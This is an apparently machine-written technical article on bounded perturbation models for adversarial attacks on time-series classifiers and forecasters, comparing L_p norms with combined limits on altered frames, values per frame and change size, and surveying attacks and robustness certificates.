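# Bounded perturbation models for time-series inputs: limits on the frames, the values per frame and the size of each change

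## Frames, values and adversarial changes

A time series is a set of measurements in time order, such as the readings of a heart monitor, the images of a video or the pressure wave of a spoken sentence. Machine-learning systems classify time series and make forecasts from them, and a small deliberate change to the input can cause errors in both tasks. A bounded perturbation model defines which changes an attacker may make. This definition is needed to test a system against such changes or to prove that it withstands them.

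One general bounded perturbation model for time series limits how many frames (moments in the record) an attacker may alter, how many values the attacker may alter in each frame, and how much each value may change. Most published attacks and proofs set only one or two of these limits, so this model is best read as a generalization of models that researchers have used separately.

### A sequence as a table

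A table with $T$ rows and $d$ columns can represent the record. Each row is a frame, which holds everything the system receives at one time step, and each number in the row is a value. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) defines a time series as an ordered set of $T$ real values, which is the same table with one column.

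A pump with three sensors (temperature, pressure and vibration) that report once a second produces 60 frames of 3 values each in a minute. Two seconds of grey video at 25 images a second, with 100 by 100 pixels in each image, has 50 frames of 10,000 values. For sound, a frame is a short slice of the recording. One second of sound recorded at 16,000 samples a second and cut into 10-millisecond slices has 100 frames of 160 values. Because the number of values per frame varies so much, the same limit can have very different effects. An attacker who may alter three values per frame can change every pump reading, but only three pixels in each image of the video.

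The perturbation, $\delta$, is the altered table minus the clean one. It has the same $T$ rows and $d$ columns, with a zero wherever the attacker did not change a value.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the system's output changes. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classes the use of such inputs as evasion, or a deployment-time attack. The attacker changes only the inputs to the trained model while it is in use. Poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data, is a separate problem.

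Ismail Fawaz and colleagues describe a neural network that correctly identifies the spectrum of a batch of coffee beans as Robusta. After a small perturbation, it labels the same batch Arabica, the more valuable bean, so a dishonest seller could profit. (A spectrum runs over wavelength instead of time, but the table has the same layout.) Their formal definition requires that the altered series $X'$ get a different label from the original $X$, and that the distance between the two be at most some budget $\epsilon$. They also look for the smallest change that flips the label.

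To find such changes they borrowed two attacks from image research. The simpler one, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, uses the model's loss $J$, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The gradient of the loss gives, for every value in the input, the direction in which a small move raises it. The attack moves every value by $\epsilon$ in that direction:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_X J(X, Y)\right)$$

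Ismail Fawaz and colleagues tested two attacks that can change every value in every frame, limited only by the size of each change. One attack takes a single step. The other, the Basic Iterative Method, takes many smaller steps and, after each one, limits each value's total change to $\epsilon$. They ran both against a standard network on 85 public datasets, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.1 for the iterative attack. Average accuracy fell by 43.2% under the one-step attack and by 56.89% under the iterative one.

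Short series were harder to attack. The dataset with the shortest series, 24 readings each, was the second hardest of the 85, which Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attribute to the attacker having fewer values to change. This is plausible, but half of the archive's simulated datasets also ranked among the six hardest, so length is probably not the only factor.

### What the attacker knows

Vassilev and colleagues also classify attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and training data, and can compute the gradient above directly. A black-box attacker knows little or none of this and can at most send inputs to the model and observe its outputs. A grey-box attacker is in between and might, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters.

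An attacker can still craft effective perturbations without access to the model's internals. If the model returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change with the input. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary where the label changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it and use the resulting inputs against the real target. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that perturbed time series built against one network architecture also worked against others.

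The three limits determine which changes the attacker may make, regardless of the attacker's access to the model. Greater access helps the attacker search among those changes more effectively. Researchers often assume white-box access because they want to know the worst case.

### Labels and forecasts

A classifier outputs one label from a fixed list, while a forecaster outputs one or more numbers. A successful attack on a classifier is easy to define: the label changes when it should not. A forecast nearly always moves a little when its input moves, so someone has to decide how much movement counts as a failure. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) studied only classifiers in *POPQORN*, a method for proving the robustness of networks that process sequences, because a mistake is hard to define for other models.

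*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) has a definition that works for numeric outputs. With $\tau$ for the error that counts as a failure, an altered input $x'$ is adversarial for a model $f$ with true answer $y$ if

$$\|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \|f(x') - y\| \ge \tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ depends on how the forecast is used. An error of two degrees may be harmless in a weather forecast but disastrous in a chemical reactor. Under this definition, an unchanged input counts as adversarial if the clean forecast is already wrong by $\tau$, so it makes sense to apply the test only where the clean forecast was accurate.

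Attackers of forecasts also have more goals to choose from. *INTARG* (2026), a paper on real-time attacks against time-series models, lists work on attacks that make the forecast worse, steer it towards a chosen value, or make it consistently high or low. This literature is newer and smaller than the one on images. According to *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), existing attacks on forecasts still compute a separate perturbation for each input sample, a practice carried over from image research that causes problems when successive samples share readings.

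### Measuring a perturbation

The usual measures of the size of a change are the $L_p$ norms, each of which reduces the whole table $\delta$ to one number. $L_0$ counts the entries that are not zero. $L_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. $L_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is ordinary straight-line distance. $L_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of any entry.

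Here is a perturbation of three frames by two values:

| | Sensor A | Sensor B |
|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Frame 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Frame 3 | 1.2 | 0 |

The four norms are:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = 3$$
$$\|\delta\|_1 = 0.3 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.9$$
$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{0.09 + 0.16 + 1.44} = \sqrt{1.69} = 1.3$$
$$\|\delta\|_\infty = 1.2$$

If the attacker doubles every entry, the last three norms double but $L_0$ stays at 3. $L_0$ is therefore not a true norm, although it is still called one. A cap on $L_0$ alone lets the attacker change a few values by any amount. If only $L_\infty$ is capped, the attacker can change every value, but only slightly.

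The three limits apply to different quantities in the same table. The attacker altered two frames, altered at most two values in any one frame, and changed no value by more than 1.2. The largest change is the $L_\infty$ norm. None of the four norms gives the number of altered frames or the number of altered values per frame. For example, $L_0$ would still be 3 if the three altered values were in three different frames.

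Papers on sequences often apply a norm to each frame separately, which can make their figures hard to compare. In the table above, the $L_2$ norm is 0.5 for frame 1, zero for frame 2 and 1.2 for frame 3. Ko and colleagues let every frame change by up to $\epsilon$ and note that this permits a total distortion of $T^{1/p}\epsilon$ over $T$ frames. With four frames, that is $4\epsilon$ in $L_1$, $2\epsilon$ in $L_2$ and $\epsilon$ in $L_\infty$. Readers therefore need to know whether a quoted $\epsilon$ applies to each frame or to the whole sequence.

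### How an early change reaches a late output

Many of the systems in this literature are recurrent neural networks. Such a network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every frame. In the notation of Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *RNN-Guard*, the update is

$$h^{(t)} = \text{layer}\left(x^{(t)}, h^{(t-1)}\right)$$

where $x^{(t)}$ is the current frame and $h^{(t-1)}$ the state left over from the frame before. The network computes its output from the last state, so a change to frame 1 can alter the first state, through it the second, and so on to the answer.

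### Attacks and certificates

The natural measure of a network's robustness on a given input is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the output. Ko and colleagues cite a proof that finding this size exactly is NP-hard even for networks built from ReLUs, one of the simplest and most common units. In practice, researchers calculate lower and upper bounds on it.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the output for a given input. If an attacker flips the label with a perturbation of size 0.25, the minimum is at most 0.25, and a better attack might find a smaller one. A certificate gives a lower bound. It is a proof that no permitted perturbation changes the output on that input, so if it covers every perturbation up to size 0.02, the minimum cannot be below 0.02. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of the field, describes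 these bounds in terms of risk, with the proof giving the most risk the system may face and the successful attack giving the least.

The largest change certified as safe can be much smaller than the change an attack needs to succeed. Ko and colleagues computed both sizes for recurrent networks that classify handwritten digits, each fed in as a sequence of frames. For a network with 4 frames and 32 hidden units, the average certified $L_\infty$ size was 0.0190 and the average size of a successful attack was 0.2561, over thirteen times larger. With 14 frames, the certified average fell to 0.0083, while the attack average rose slightly to 0.2891. This suggests a looser proof on longer sequences more than a weaker network, though an attack that works poorly on long inputs would produce the same pattern.

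The same logic applies when researchers count inputs instead of measuring distances. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) defines robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly, both unperturbed and under every permitted perturbation. An attack can only overstate this share, because every input it fails to break counts as robust. Vassilev and colleagues give reason for caution, describing a run of published defences that looked strong against weak attacks but failed against better ones, including 13 that one team got past.

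A certificate errs in the other direction and can miss inputs that are robust. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) explain that the exact range of a network's outputs is too hard to compute, so the proof uses a simpler range that is certain to contain it. The proof succeeds if the lowest score the correct label could get in that range is above the highest score any other label could get. In their invented example, these scores are 0.18 and 0.21, so the proof fails. A finer calculation on the same input succeeds, which shows that the network was robust and the first estimate was too crude. Recurrence makes this worse because any excess width in the estimated range at an early frame passes through the hidden state into every later frame.

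Ko and colleagues also computed certificates for one frame at a time, holding the others fixed, on networks that identify digits from pen strokes. Later points in a stroke tended to tolerate larger changes than earlier ones, partly because each frame records the pen's displacement from the previous point, so an early change shifts everything drawn afterwards.

Certifying each frame separately does not certify the whole sequence. Zhang and colleagues prove that robustness against changes to all frames implies robustness against changes to one, but that the reverse does not hold. For example, suppose an alarm sounds when the sum of its readings passes a threshold. The clean sum is 1.5 below the threshold, and the attacker may raise each reading by at most 1. Changing any one frame cannot set off the alarm, so a certificate for each frame would be correct, but raising two readings by 1 each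 would set it off.

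## Why one norm describes changes to a sequence badly

A single-norm model caps one $L_p$ norm of the whole perturbation, most often $L_\infty$. Researchers call the set of perturbations under the cap a ball, although the $L_\infty$ ball is shaped like a box. The practice comes from image research. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) built attacks for $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ because most earlier work had used one of those three. They did not claim that any of the three was best, and noted that each domain needs its own distance measure.

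Suppose a classifier reads 17 sensors over 30 frames, for a total of 510 values, and a change of 0.1 in any one value is small.

### What each norm leaves open

An $L_\infty$ limit of 0.1 lets the attacker change all 510 values by 0.1 each. This requires control of every sensor for the whole recording, or access to the data after the sensors have produced it. Someone who has tampered with a single sensor controls only 30 values. If the classifier's score were the sum of its inputs, the first attacker could shift it by 51 and the second by only 3.

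The force of this objection depends on which values the attacker can change. The dishonest coffee seller submits a whole spectrum and can change every value in it. But if an attacker controls only one of the 17 sensors, a high success rate under $L_\infty$ is weak evidence of danger, because the attack may have relied on changing readings from the other 16.

An $L_2$ cap has a different problem, which is that it pools the allowance. If all 510 values move by 0.1, the $L_2$ length of the perturbation is

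$$0.1 \times \sqrt{510} \approx 2.26$$

An $L_2$ ball must therefore have a radius of at least 2.26 to include that perturbation, but a ball of that radius also lets the attacker change a single value by 2.26, over 22 times the intended limit. A smaller radius would reduce this spike but would also rule out the small change to every value. $L_2$ is a reasonable choice when the attacker is constrained by total energy, as someone jamming a radio signal might be, but a faulty or hacked sensor has no such constraint.

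*Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting adversarial images, points out that an $L_0$ cap does not limit the size of each change. This matters less for images, because a pixel can change by no more than the difference between black and white. A sensor reading may have a much wider range, or no fixed range.

Large changes to a few values can also be conspicuous in a time series. In *TSFool*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel of a photograph and one reading of a heart trace by the same relative amount, 37.72%. The change was hard to notice in the photograph but appeared as a visible spike in the heart trace. They present this as a toy case, and visibility matters only if a person looks at the trace, but it shows that two perturbations with the same $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ norms can differ greatly in how noticeable they are.

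Another difficulty with $L_0$ is choosing what to count. Carlini and Wagner counted groups of values, treating a colour pixel as altered if any of its three colour values changed. The same choice arises with sequences. If $L_0$ counts single values, changing one sensor in all 30 frames gives the same total as changing 17 sensors in one frame and 13 in the next, although these are very different attacks.

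Finally, a fixed $L_\infty$ cap permits more total change as the recording gets longer. At 0.1 per value, the absolute changes can add up to 51 over 30 frames and 510 over 300 frames. This growth is correct for noise, since a longer recording contains more noisy readings, but wrong for an attacker who can interfere for only five frames. A fixed $L_2$ cap can be too strict for longer recordings, since a radius of 2.26 allows every value to change by 0.1 over 30 frames but by only 0.032 over 300. Neither norm separately limits how long the interference lasts.

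### Changes that alter the correct answer

A limit on the frames, the values per frame and the size of each change would deal with all four problems. $L_p$ norms also measure similarity between time series badly. An adversarial example is supposed to leave the correct label unchanged. If the perturbation is large enough to turn a recording of walking into a plausible recording of climbing stairs, the classifier is right to change its output.

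Belkhouja and Doppa (2022) found in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* that standard attacks can make changes this large. In a dataset of chlorine concentrations with three classes, some series from different classes were within an $L_2$ distance of 0.3 of each other. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.3, made changes of about that length on average. In a dataset of human activities, a Carlini-Wagner attack changed some values by 1.5 or more, while many pairs of series with different labels had an $L_\infty$ distance below 1.5.

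The chlorine figures also show that papers use $\epsilon$ loosely. Each series has 166 readings, so moving every reading by 0.3 would give an $L_2$ length of about 3.9. The average length of 0.3 suggests that Belkhouja and Doppa applied $\epsilon$ to the length of the whole perturbation, rather than moving each value by $\epsilon$ as another version of this attack does.

If two series with different correct labels are within 0.3 of each other, a classifier can pass a test that requires constant output within 0.3 of each only by mislabeling at least one of them. This proves that 0.3 is too large a radius for those series, but not that $L_2$ is the wrong norm, because a smaller radius would avoid the conflict.

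However, the attacks may then stop working. In *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022) reported that two standard attacks on WISDM, another activity dataset, needed $\epsilon$ of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of the series, while some series from different classes were no more than 2 apart. They take this as a fault in the norm, but it could also be a sign that the classifier is fairly robust to changes that preserve the label. Knowing what share of the series have such a close neighbour in another class would help to decide between these readings, but neither paper reports it.

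### Limiting statistical features

Belkhouja and Doppa proposed to limit how much a series' summary statistics change, instead of how much its values change. Their method, TSA-STAT, computes a set of features $S_1, \ldots, S_m$ and requires that each stay within its own bound:

$$\|S_i(X_{adv}) - S_i(X)\|_\infty \le \epsilon_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

Each feature has one value per sensor, so the norm here is the size of the largest change in that feature at any sensor. In the experiments, the features were the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how much weight lies in extreme values).

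The attack transforms the series $X$ with a polynomial, such as $a_0 + a_1X$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are tables of coefficients with one entry for each value in the series. Gradient descent adjusts the coefficients to reduce two losses together. One loss falls as the classifier's output moves towards the attacker's chosen label, and the other falls as the features of the altered series approach those of the original.

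Belkhouja and Doppa then used the altered series for adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples with their original labels. If the altered series belonged to another class, those labels would be wrong, and training on them should lower accuracy on clean data. Training on the output of standard attacks did lower accuracy, but training on TSA-STAT's output did not, and in some cases it raised accuracy, from 90% to 97% on one dataset and from 83% to 96% for a different network on the chlorine data. This is indirect evidence that TSA-STAT preserves labels better, although adversarial examples can improve or harm training for other reasons too.

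A serious gap in the features, however, is that none of them depends on the order of the readings. The series 0, 3, 0, 0 has the same mean, standard deviation, root mean square, skewness and kurtosis as 0, 0, 3, 0. A heart trace played backwards scores the same on all of these features as the original. Belkhouja and Doppa's nine initial candidates included auto-correlation, which does depend on order, but they dropped it when they narrowed the list.

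They also offer a certificate for the mean. The procedure adds two kinds of random noise to the series many times, one centred on zero and one with a shifted mean, and records how often the classifier gives each label. It uses these frequencies to calculate a bound $\delta$ on the shift. On WISDM, $\delta$ was at least 1 for about 28% of the test series.

The stated guarantee covers every altered series whose mean is within $\delta$ of the original's mean. Taken literally, this cannot be right for a useful classifier, because recordings of two different activities can have the same mean. The derivation compares two noise distributions that differ only in their mean, so it supports a narrower claim about how shifting the noise affects the label that the classifier gives most often under noise.

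### Allowing for shifts in time

The second framework, DTW-AR, replaces the $L_p$ norm with dynamic time warping, a distance that allows the series to be stretched in time so that they line up. Suppose series $X$ has readings 0, 3, 0, 0 and series $Z$ has readings 0, 0, 3, 0. They have the same peak, one frame apart. Compared frame by frame, they differ by 3 in two places, so their $L_2$ distance is $\sqrt{18}$, or about 4.24.

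Dynamic time warping compares every reading of $X$ with every reading of $Z$ in a table. The number in row $i$ and column $j$ is the lowest total cost of lining up the first $i$ readings of $X$ with the first $j$ readings of $Z$:

$$C_{i,j} = |X_i - Z_j| + \min\left(C_{i-1,j-1},\; C_{i,j-1},\; C_{i-1,j}\right)$$

The first term measures the mismatch between two readings, which in this example is their absolute difference. Each cell's value is that difference plus the smallest value among the cells above it, to its left, and diagonally above and to the left.

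| | $Z_1 = 0$ | $Z_2 = 0$ | $Z_3 = 3$ | $Z_4 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1 = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| $X_2 = 3$ | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| $X_3 = 0$ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| $X_4 = 0$ | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

1. The top-left cell compares 0 with 0, so it holds 0.
2. The next cell to the right matches $X_1$ with $Z_2$ as well, again at no cost. In effect, $X$ pauses for one frame.
3. The cell for the two peaks, in row 2 and column 3, has a matching cost of 0. Its three neighbours hold 3, 3 and 0, so it holds 0.
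4. The remaining readings of $X$ both match $Z_4$ at no cost, and the bottom-right cell holds 0.

The bottom-right cell is the warping distance. It is zero here, because the two series differ only in timing.

The sequence of matched cells is an alignment path. The diagonal path matches each frame with its counterpart, and summing the squared differences along it gives the squared $L_2$ distance. Dynamic time warping takes the smallest sum over all paths, including the diagonal, so its distance is never larger than the squared $L_2$ distance. Belkhouja and colleagues prove that the set of series within a given warping distance is strictly larger than the set within the same squared $L_2$ distance.

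They present the larger set as an advantage, since it contains attacks that an $L_2$ search would miss. But the larger set also contains every series in the $L_2$ set, including any that belong to another class. Warping can solve the problem of changed labels only if it allows a tighter bound. Their plots of one dataset give some support for this, since series of the same class cluster more clearly under warping than under $L_2$.

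Computing the full table at every step of an attack would be slow because the number of cells grows with the square of the series' length. DTW-AR picks a random alignment path and keeps the sum of the distances along that path low. The warping distance is the smallest such sum over all paths, so it cannot exceed the sum along this one. Different paths also lead to different adversarial examples.

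Even a warping distance needs an extra limit on how far time may stretch, because some paths match one frame of a series with many frames of the other. Belkhouja and colleagues found that such a path produced a series that no longer resembled the original, so they excluded paths that come too close to the corners of the table.

Training on DTW-AR's examples raised accuracy on clean heartbeat recordings from 70% to 75%, while training on examples from each of the $L_2$-based attacks lowered clean accuracy on at least one dataset. Whether warping is a good measure still depends on the task. A slightly slower gesture is still the same gesture, but a classifier that diagnoses irregular heartbeats may need to detect such differences in timing.

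### Distance from a class

Wang and colleagues addressed the problem of changed labels differently, by comparing the altered series with whole classes instead of with the original alone. They measured its distance from the centre of its true class and from the centre of the class the model mistook it for, then scaled each distance by how spread out that class is. Their camouflage coefficient is the first scaled distance divided by the second. A value below 1 means that the altered series is still closer to its true class after this scaling.

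Their attack, TSFool, targets recurrent networks. It looks for a natural series that the network misclassifies despite closely resembling others of its true class. It then takes a similar series that the network classifies correctly, moves it towards the misclassified one until the label is about to change, and adds a little noise to change the label. Averaged over ten datasets, the coefficient was 0.81 for TSFool and 1.08 for the Fast Gradient Sign Method, so series altered by the Fast Gradient Sign Method were typically closer to the wrong class. This fits Belkhouja and Doppa's finding about that method.

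Wang and colleagues also measured warping distances on a set of heart recordings. The average distance between the altered and original series was 0.6397 for TSFool and 1.1685 for projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard iterative attack. However, TSFool's perturbations averaged only 4.63% of the input's range across the ten datasets, compared with 22.71% for PGD. Its shorter warping distance may therefore be due only to smaller changes, not to better use of shifts in time.

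A study with 65 volunteers gave the coefficient moderate support. The volunteers compared seven heart recordings altered by TSFool with both classes. Most of those who expressed a preference chose the true class for five recordings and the wrong class for the other two. The volunteers also judged TSFool's version a better fit to the true class than PGD's in all seven cases.

### What the three limits do not repair

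Limits on frames, values and sizes do not measure how much a perturbation changes the meaning of a sequence either. In the warping example, shifting the peak changes two frames by 3 each, so any small size limit forbids it. Shifting a long, busy recording by one frame changes nearly every frame. Both shifts count as large perturbations under these limits, although a person might see no difference.

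A tight limit on the number of changed frames can still permit changes that alter the correct label. If a spike in two frames is all that distinguishes a fault from normal operation, an attacker who can change two frames by enough can remove the only evidence of the fault.

The four norms also don't measure the shape of a change. An attacker could add 0.1 to one sensor's value in every frame, or alternate between adding and subtracting 0.1. Both perturbations alter the same number of frames and values, and the changes are the same size, so all four norms are equal. But the first looks like a badly calibrated sensor and the second like a rapid vibration. According to *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a study of images, there is no established measure of how smooth an adversarial perturbation is. The paper proposes blurring the perturbation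 and measuring how much it changes, since blurring has little effect on something already smooth.

Some realistic disturbances have a shape that separate limits cannot describe. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) replaces the $L_\infty$ ball with disturbances chosen after discussions with domain experts: random noise, missing data, a rescaling of the whole series, and a steady drift that simulates a deteriorating sensor. A limit on frames describes missing data quite well, but not drift. A drift of 0.01 per frame reaches 0.3 after 30 frames, so the limits would have to allow changes of up to 0.3 in every frame, which would also allow large swings that a drifting sensor would not produce.

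A perturbation model also needs a separate rule for how changes to different inputs relate. For example, *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* requires a reading that appears in several overlapping samples to change by the same amount in each.

### The case for $L_\infty$

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to use $L_\infty$. Alemany and Pissinou (2020) chose it in *The Dilemma Between Data Transformations and Adversarial Robustness for Time Series Application Systems* to attack a recurrent network that recognizes 12 physical activities from 22 body-sensor features. They call the $L_\infty$ ball an optimal and natural notion and cite Carlini and Wagner among others, although Carlini and Wagner had only reported that other researchers held this view. They add that if $\epsilon$ is small, the trends in a series will look the same even when every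 value has changed.

Alemany and Pissinou define the limit incorrectly. Their definition caps "the sum of all perturbations" at $\epsilon$, which is closer to $L_1$, while $L_\infty$ caps the largest single change. Attacks on their basic network reached a 30% success rate at $\epsilon = 0.51$. A cap of 0.51 on the sum would let the 22 values of a single frame move by an average of 0.023 each. Under $L_\infty$, each value can move by 0.51, and changes of that size may well be visible. They ran a standard $L_\infty$ attack from a software library, so the error is probably only in the description.

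A stronger argument for $L_\infty$ is that its ball contains every perturbation with the same size limit. If an attacker may change three frames, two values in each and no value by more than 0.1, every possible perturbation lies in the $L_\infty$ ball of radius 0.1. A certificate for that ball therefore covers this attacker and any other limits on frames and values at the same size. If the sensors have different size limits, the certificate must cover the largest, or use a box with a different width for each sensor.

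The converse does not hold. If the classifier that adds up its 510 inputs has a sum 10 below the threshold for a different label, the $L_\infty$ attacker can shift the sum by 51 and change the label, so robustness over the whole ball cannot be certified. The attacker with one sensor can shift the sum by only 3, which is too little to change the label. Using the $L_\infty$ norm alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the system is vulnerable to the one-sensor attacker.

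$L_\infty$ also suits noise that affects every reading. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, studied a classifier at CERN that helps operators align a crystal, which steers stray particles out of the beam. The classifier reads signals from two radiation monitors, and electronic noise affects every reading of both. Fink and colleagues gave each monitor its own $L_\infty$ limit, based on the spread of its noise, and applied it to the raw signal, because a plain $L_\infty$ ball around the normalized signal can include inputs that no permitted change to the raw signal would produce.

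Even in this case one limit was not enough. Fluctuations in the beam affect both monitors together, so Fink and colleagues split the change to monitor $c$ at time $t$ into a shared part and an independent part:

$$\delta_{t,c} = \epsilon_c^{\text{com}}\,\delta_t^{\text{com}} + \epsilon_c^{\text{ind}}\,\delta_{t,c}^{\text{ind}}$$

The two $\delta$ terms on the right lie between −1 and 1, and the $\epsilon$ terms set their scale. Suppose the shared scale is 0.8 and the independent scale is 0.2 for both monitors. Each reading can then change by up to 1, as in an $L_\infty$ ball of radius 1. But the ball also allows one reading to rise by 1 while the other falls by 1, a difference of 2, whereas with the shared term the two changes differ by at most 0.4.

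Fink and colleagues then trained the classifier on adversarial examples, which raised its robust accuracy by up to 18.6% without reducing its accuracy on clean data. This result complicates Belkhouja and Doppa's claim that attacks with $L_p$ bounds make poor training material. It suggests that size limits can work well when they are based on measured noise rather than on the size an attack needs to succeed.

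A worst-case limit still overstates the likely effect of noise, because independent errors tend to cancel. If each of the 510 values in the earlier example had an independent error drawn uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1, the sum of the errors would have a standard deviation of about 1.3, compared with a worst-case sum of 51 under the $L_\infty$ limit.

$L_\infty$ is also easy to compute with. To bring a perturbation back inside the ball, an attack only has to clip each value separately. Proofs can likewise give each input its own range. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) builds a whole network around this norm. Each neuron outputs the $L_\infty$ distance between its input $x$ and a stored list of weights $w$, plus a constant $b$:

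$$\|x - w\|_\infty + b$$

If no input changes by more than $\epsilon$, the distance, and therefore the neuron's output, cannot change by more than $\epsilon$. The same bound holds for every later layer, including the final scores. If the highest score exceeds every other score by more than $2\epsilon$, no perturbation in the ball can change the predicted label.

The $L_\infty$ ball is also convex, like the $L_1$ and $L_2$ balls, which means that the average of any two permitted perturbations is permitted. Many optimization and proof methods rely on this property, but limits on counts do not have it. If an attacker may alter only one value, changing either sensor A or sensor B is permitted, but the average of those two perturbations changes both sensors and breaks the limit. An attacker under such a limit has to choose which values to alter as well as how far to move them, and the number of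 choices grows very quickly with the length of the sequence.

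## The three limits written as one set

Let $\delta$ be a perturbation with $T$ frames and $d$ values per frame, and let $\delta_t$ be its row for frame $t$. The three-limit set contains every $\delta$ that meets these conditions:

$$\text{at most } k \text{ of the rows } \delta_1, \ldots, \delta_T \text{ are nonzero}$$
$$\|\delta_t\|_0 \le m \quad \text{for every frame } t$$
$$|\delta_{t,i}| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every frame } t \text{ and value } i$$

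$S(k, m, \epsilon)$ is the set of all perturbations that satisfy the frame limit $k$, the value limit $m$ and the size limit $\epsilon$. The perturbation used earlier to illustrate the norms, with rows (0.3, −0.4), (0, 0) and (1.2, 0), belongs to $S(2, 2, 1.2)$. Lowering any of the three numbers would exclude it.

The size limit can differ between sensors, in which case $\epsilon_i$ replaces $\epsilon$. Many values also have a natural range. If white is 1, a pixel at 0.97 cannot rise by 0.1. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) combines both restrictions into one interval, so a pixel with clean value $x$ must stay between $\max(0, x - \epsilon)$ and $\min(1, x + \epsilon)$ when altered. The results below also hold with a separate interval for each value, as long as every interval contains the clean value.

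Raising any limit only adds perturbations to the set. A certificate for $S(3, 2, 0.1)$ therefore also covers $S(2, 2, 0.1)$, $S(3, 1, 0.1)$ and $S(3, 2, 0.05)$. A successful attack within one set is also a successful attack within any set with equal or higher limits.

### Known models as special cases

Several models from the literature correspond to particular settings of the three limits:

| Frame limit | Value limit | Size limit | Resulting model |
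|---|---|---|---|
| $k = T$ | $m = d$ | $\epsilon$ | $L_\infty$ ball |
| $k = 1$ | $m = d$ | $\epsilon$ | One-frame attack |
| $k = rT$ | $m = d$ | $\epsilon$ | Limit on the fraction $r$ of frames |
| $k = T$ | $m < d$ | $\epsilon$ | Limit on values per frame only |
| any $k$ | any $m$ | none | Pure sparsity |

In *RNN-Guard*, Zhang and colleagues write the one-frame set as a union, in which the attacker picks one frame and moves it within its own norm ball while the others stay clean. They write the set for attacks on all frames as a product, in which every frame moves within its own ball. These are the cases $k = 1$ and $k = T$ if the norm within each frame is $L_\infty$. (Under $L_2$, the values in a frame would share one allowance.) Their term "multi-frame attack" also covers attacks on only some of the frames, which correspond to values of $k$ between 1 and $T$, but they write out only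 the case where all frames change.

The third row of the table comes from forecasting. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked large forecasting models pre-trained on data from many fields. They argue that the number of altered time steps and the size of each change both matter, so a single $L_p$ norm is not enough. For an input of length $L$, they require

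$$\|\delta\|_0 \le rL \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Their series have one reading per time step, so a separate limit on the values per frame would have no effect. Croce and Hein use the same form for colour images. Each pixel corresponds to a frame and has three colour values, and the attacker may change all three values in up to $k$ pixels.

The last row predates all of these attacks. It comes from compressed sensing, which reconstructs signals from few measurements by using the fact that most of their entries are zero. *Hierarchical compressed sensing* (Eisert, Flinth and colleagues, 2021) defines an $(s, \sigma)$-hierarchically sparse vector as a vector divided into blocks, where at most $s$ blocks are nonzero and each has at most $\sigma$ nonzero entries. If the blocks are frames, $s$ is the frame limit and $\sigma$ the value limit. The paper's example is a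 mobile-phone base station that serves many users. Only a few users transmit at any moment, and each message has a sparse representation.

*Hierarchical Isometry Properties of Hierarchical Measurements* (2020) describes this structure as a combination of two simpler ones: block sparsity, where few blocks are active but each may be full ($m = d$), and level sparsity, where every block may be active but each is sparse ($k = T$). *Reliable recovery of hierarchically sparse signals and application in machine-type communications* (Roth, Kliesch and colleagues, 2016) credits the combined structure to earlier work, including a method called HiLasso. Two of the three limits, and much of the mathematics, therefore come from research on a problem with no attacker and no size limit.

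Hierarchical sparsity can have more than two levels. Roth and colleagues define it for any tree of nested groups, and *Hierarchically Block-Sparse Recovery With Prior Support Information* (2025) develops recovery methods for signals with many levels. In a factory where each device houses several sensors, a model could limit the number of altered frames, altered devices per frame, and altered sensors per device.

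A plain cap on $L_0$ appears in the table only when each frame has a single value. With several values per frame, no choice of $k$ and $m$ allows changes to any four values but no more than four. Setting $k = 4$ and $m = 4$ would allow four changes in one frame or across four frames, but it would also allow sixteen changes.

### Fixed and free choices

The definition lets the attacker choose different sensors in each frame. With $m = 1$, the attacker could alter the temperature in one frame and the pressure in the next. This requires access to both readings, which an attacker might get by intercepting the data on its way to the classifier, but not by tampering with the thermometer alone.

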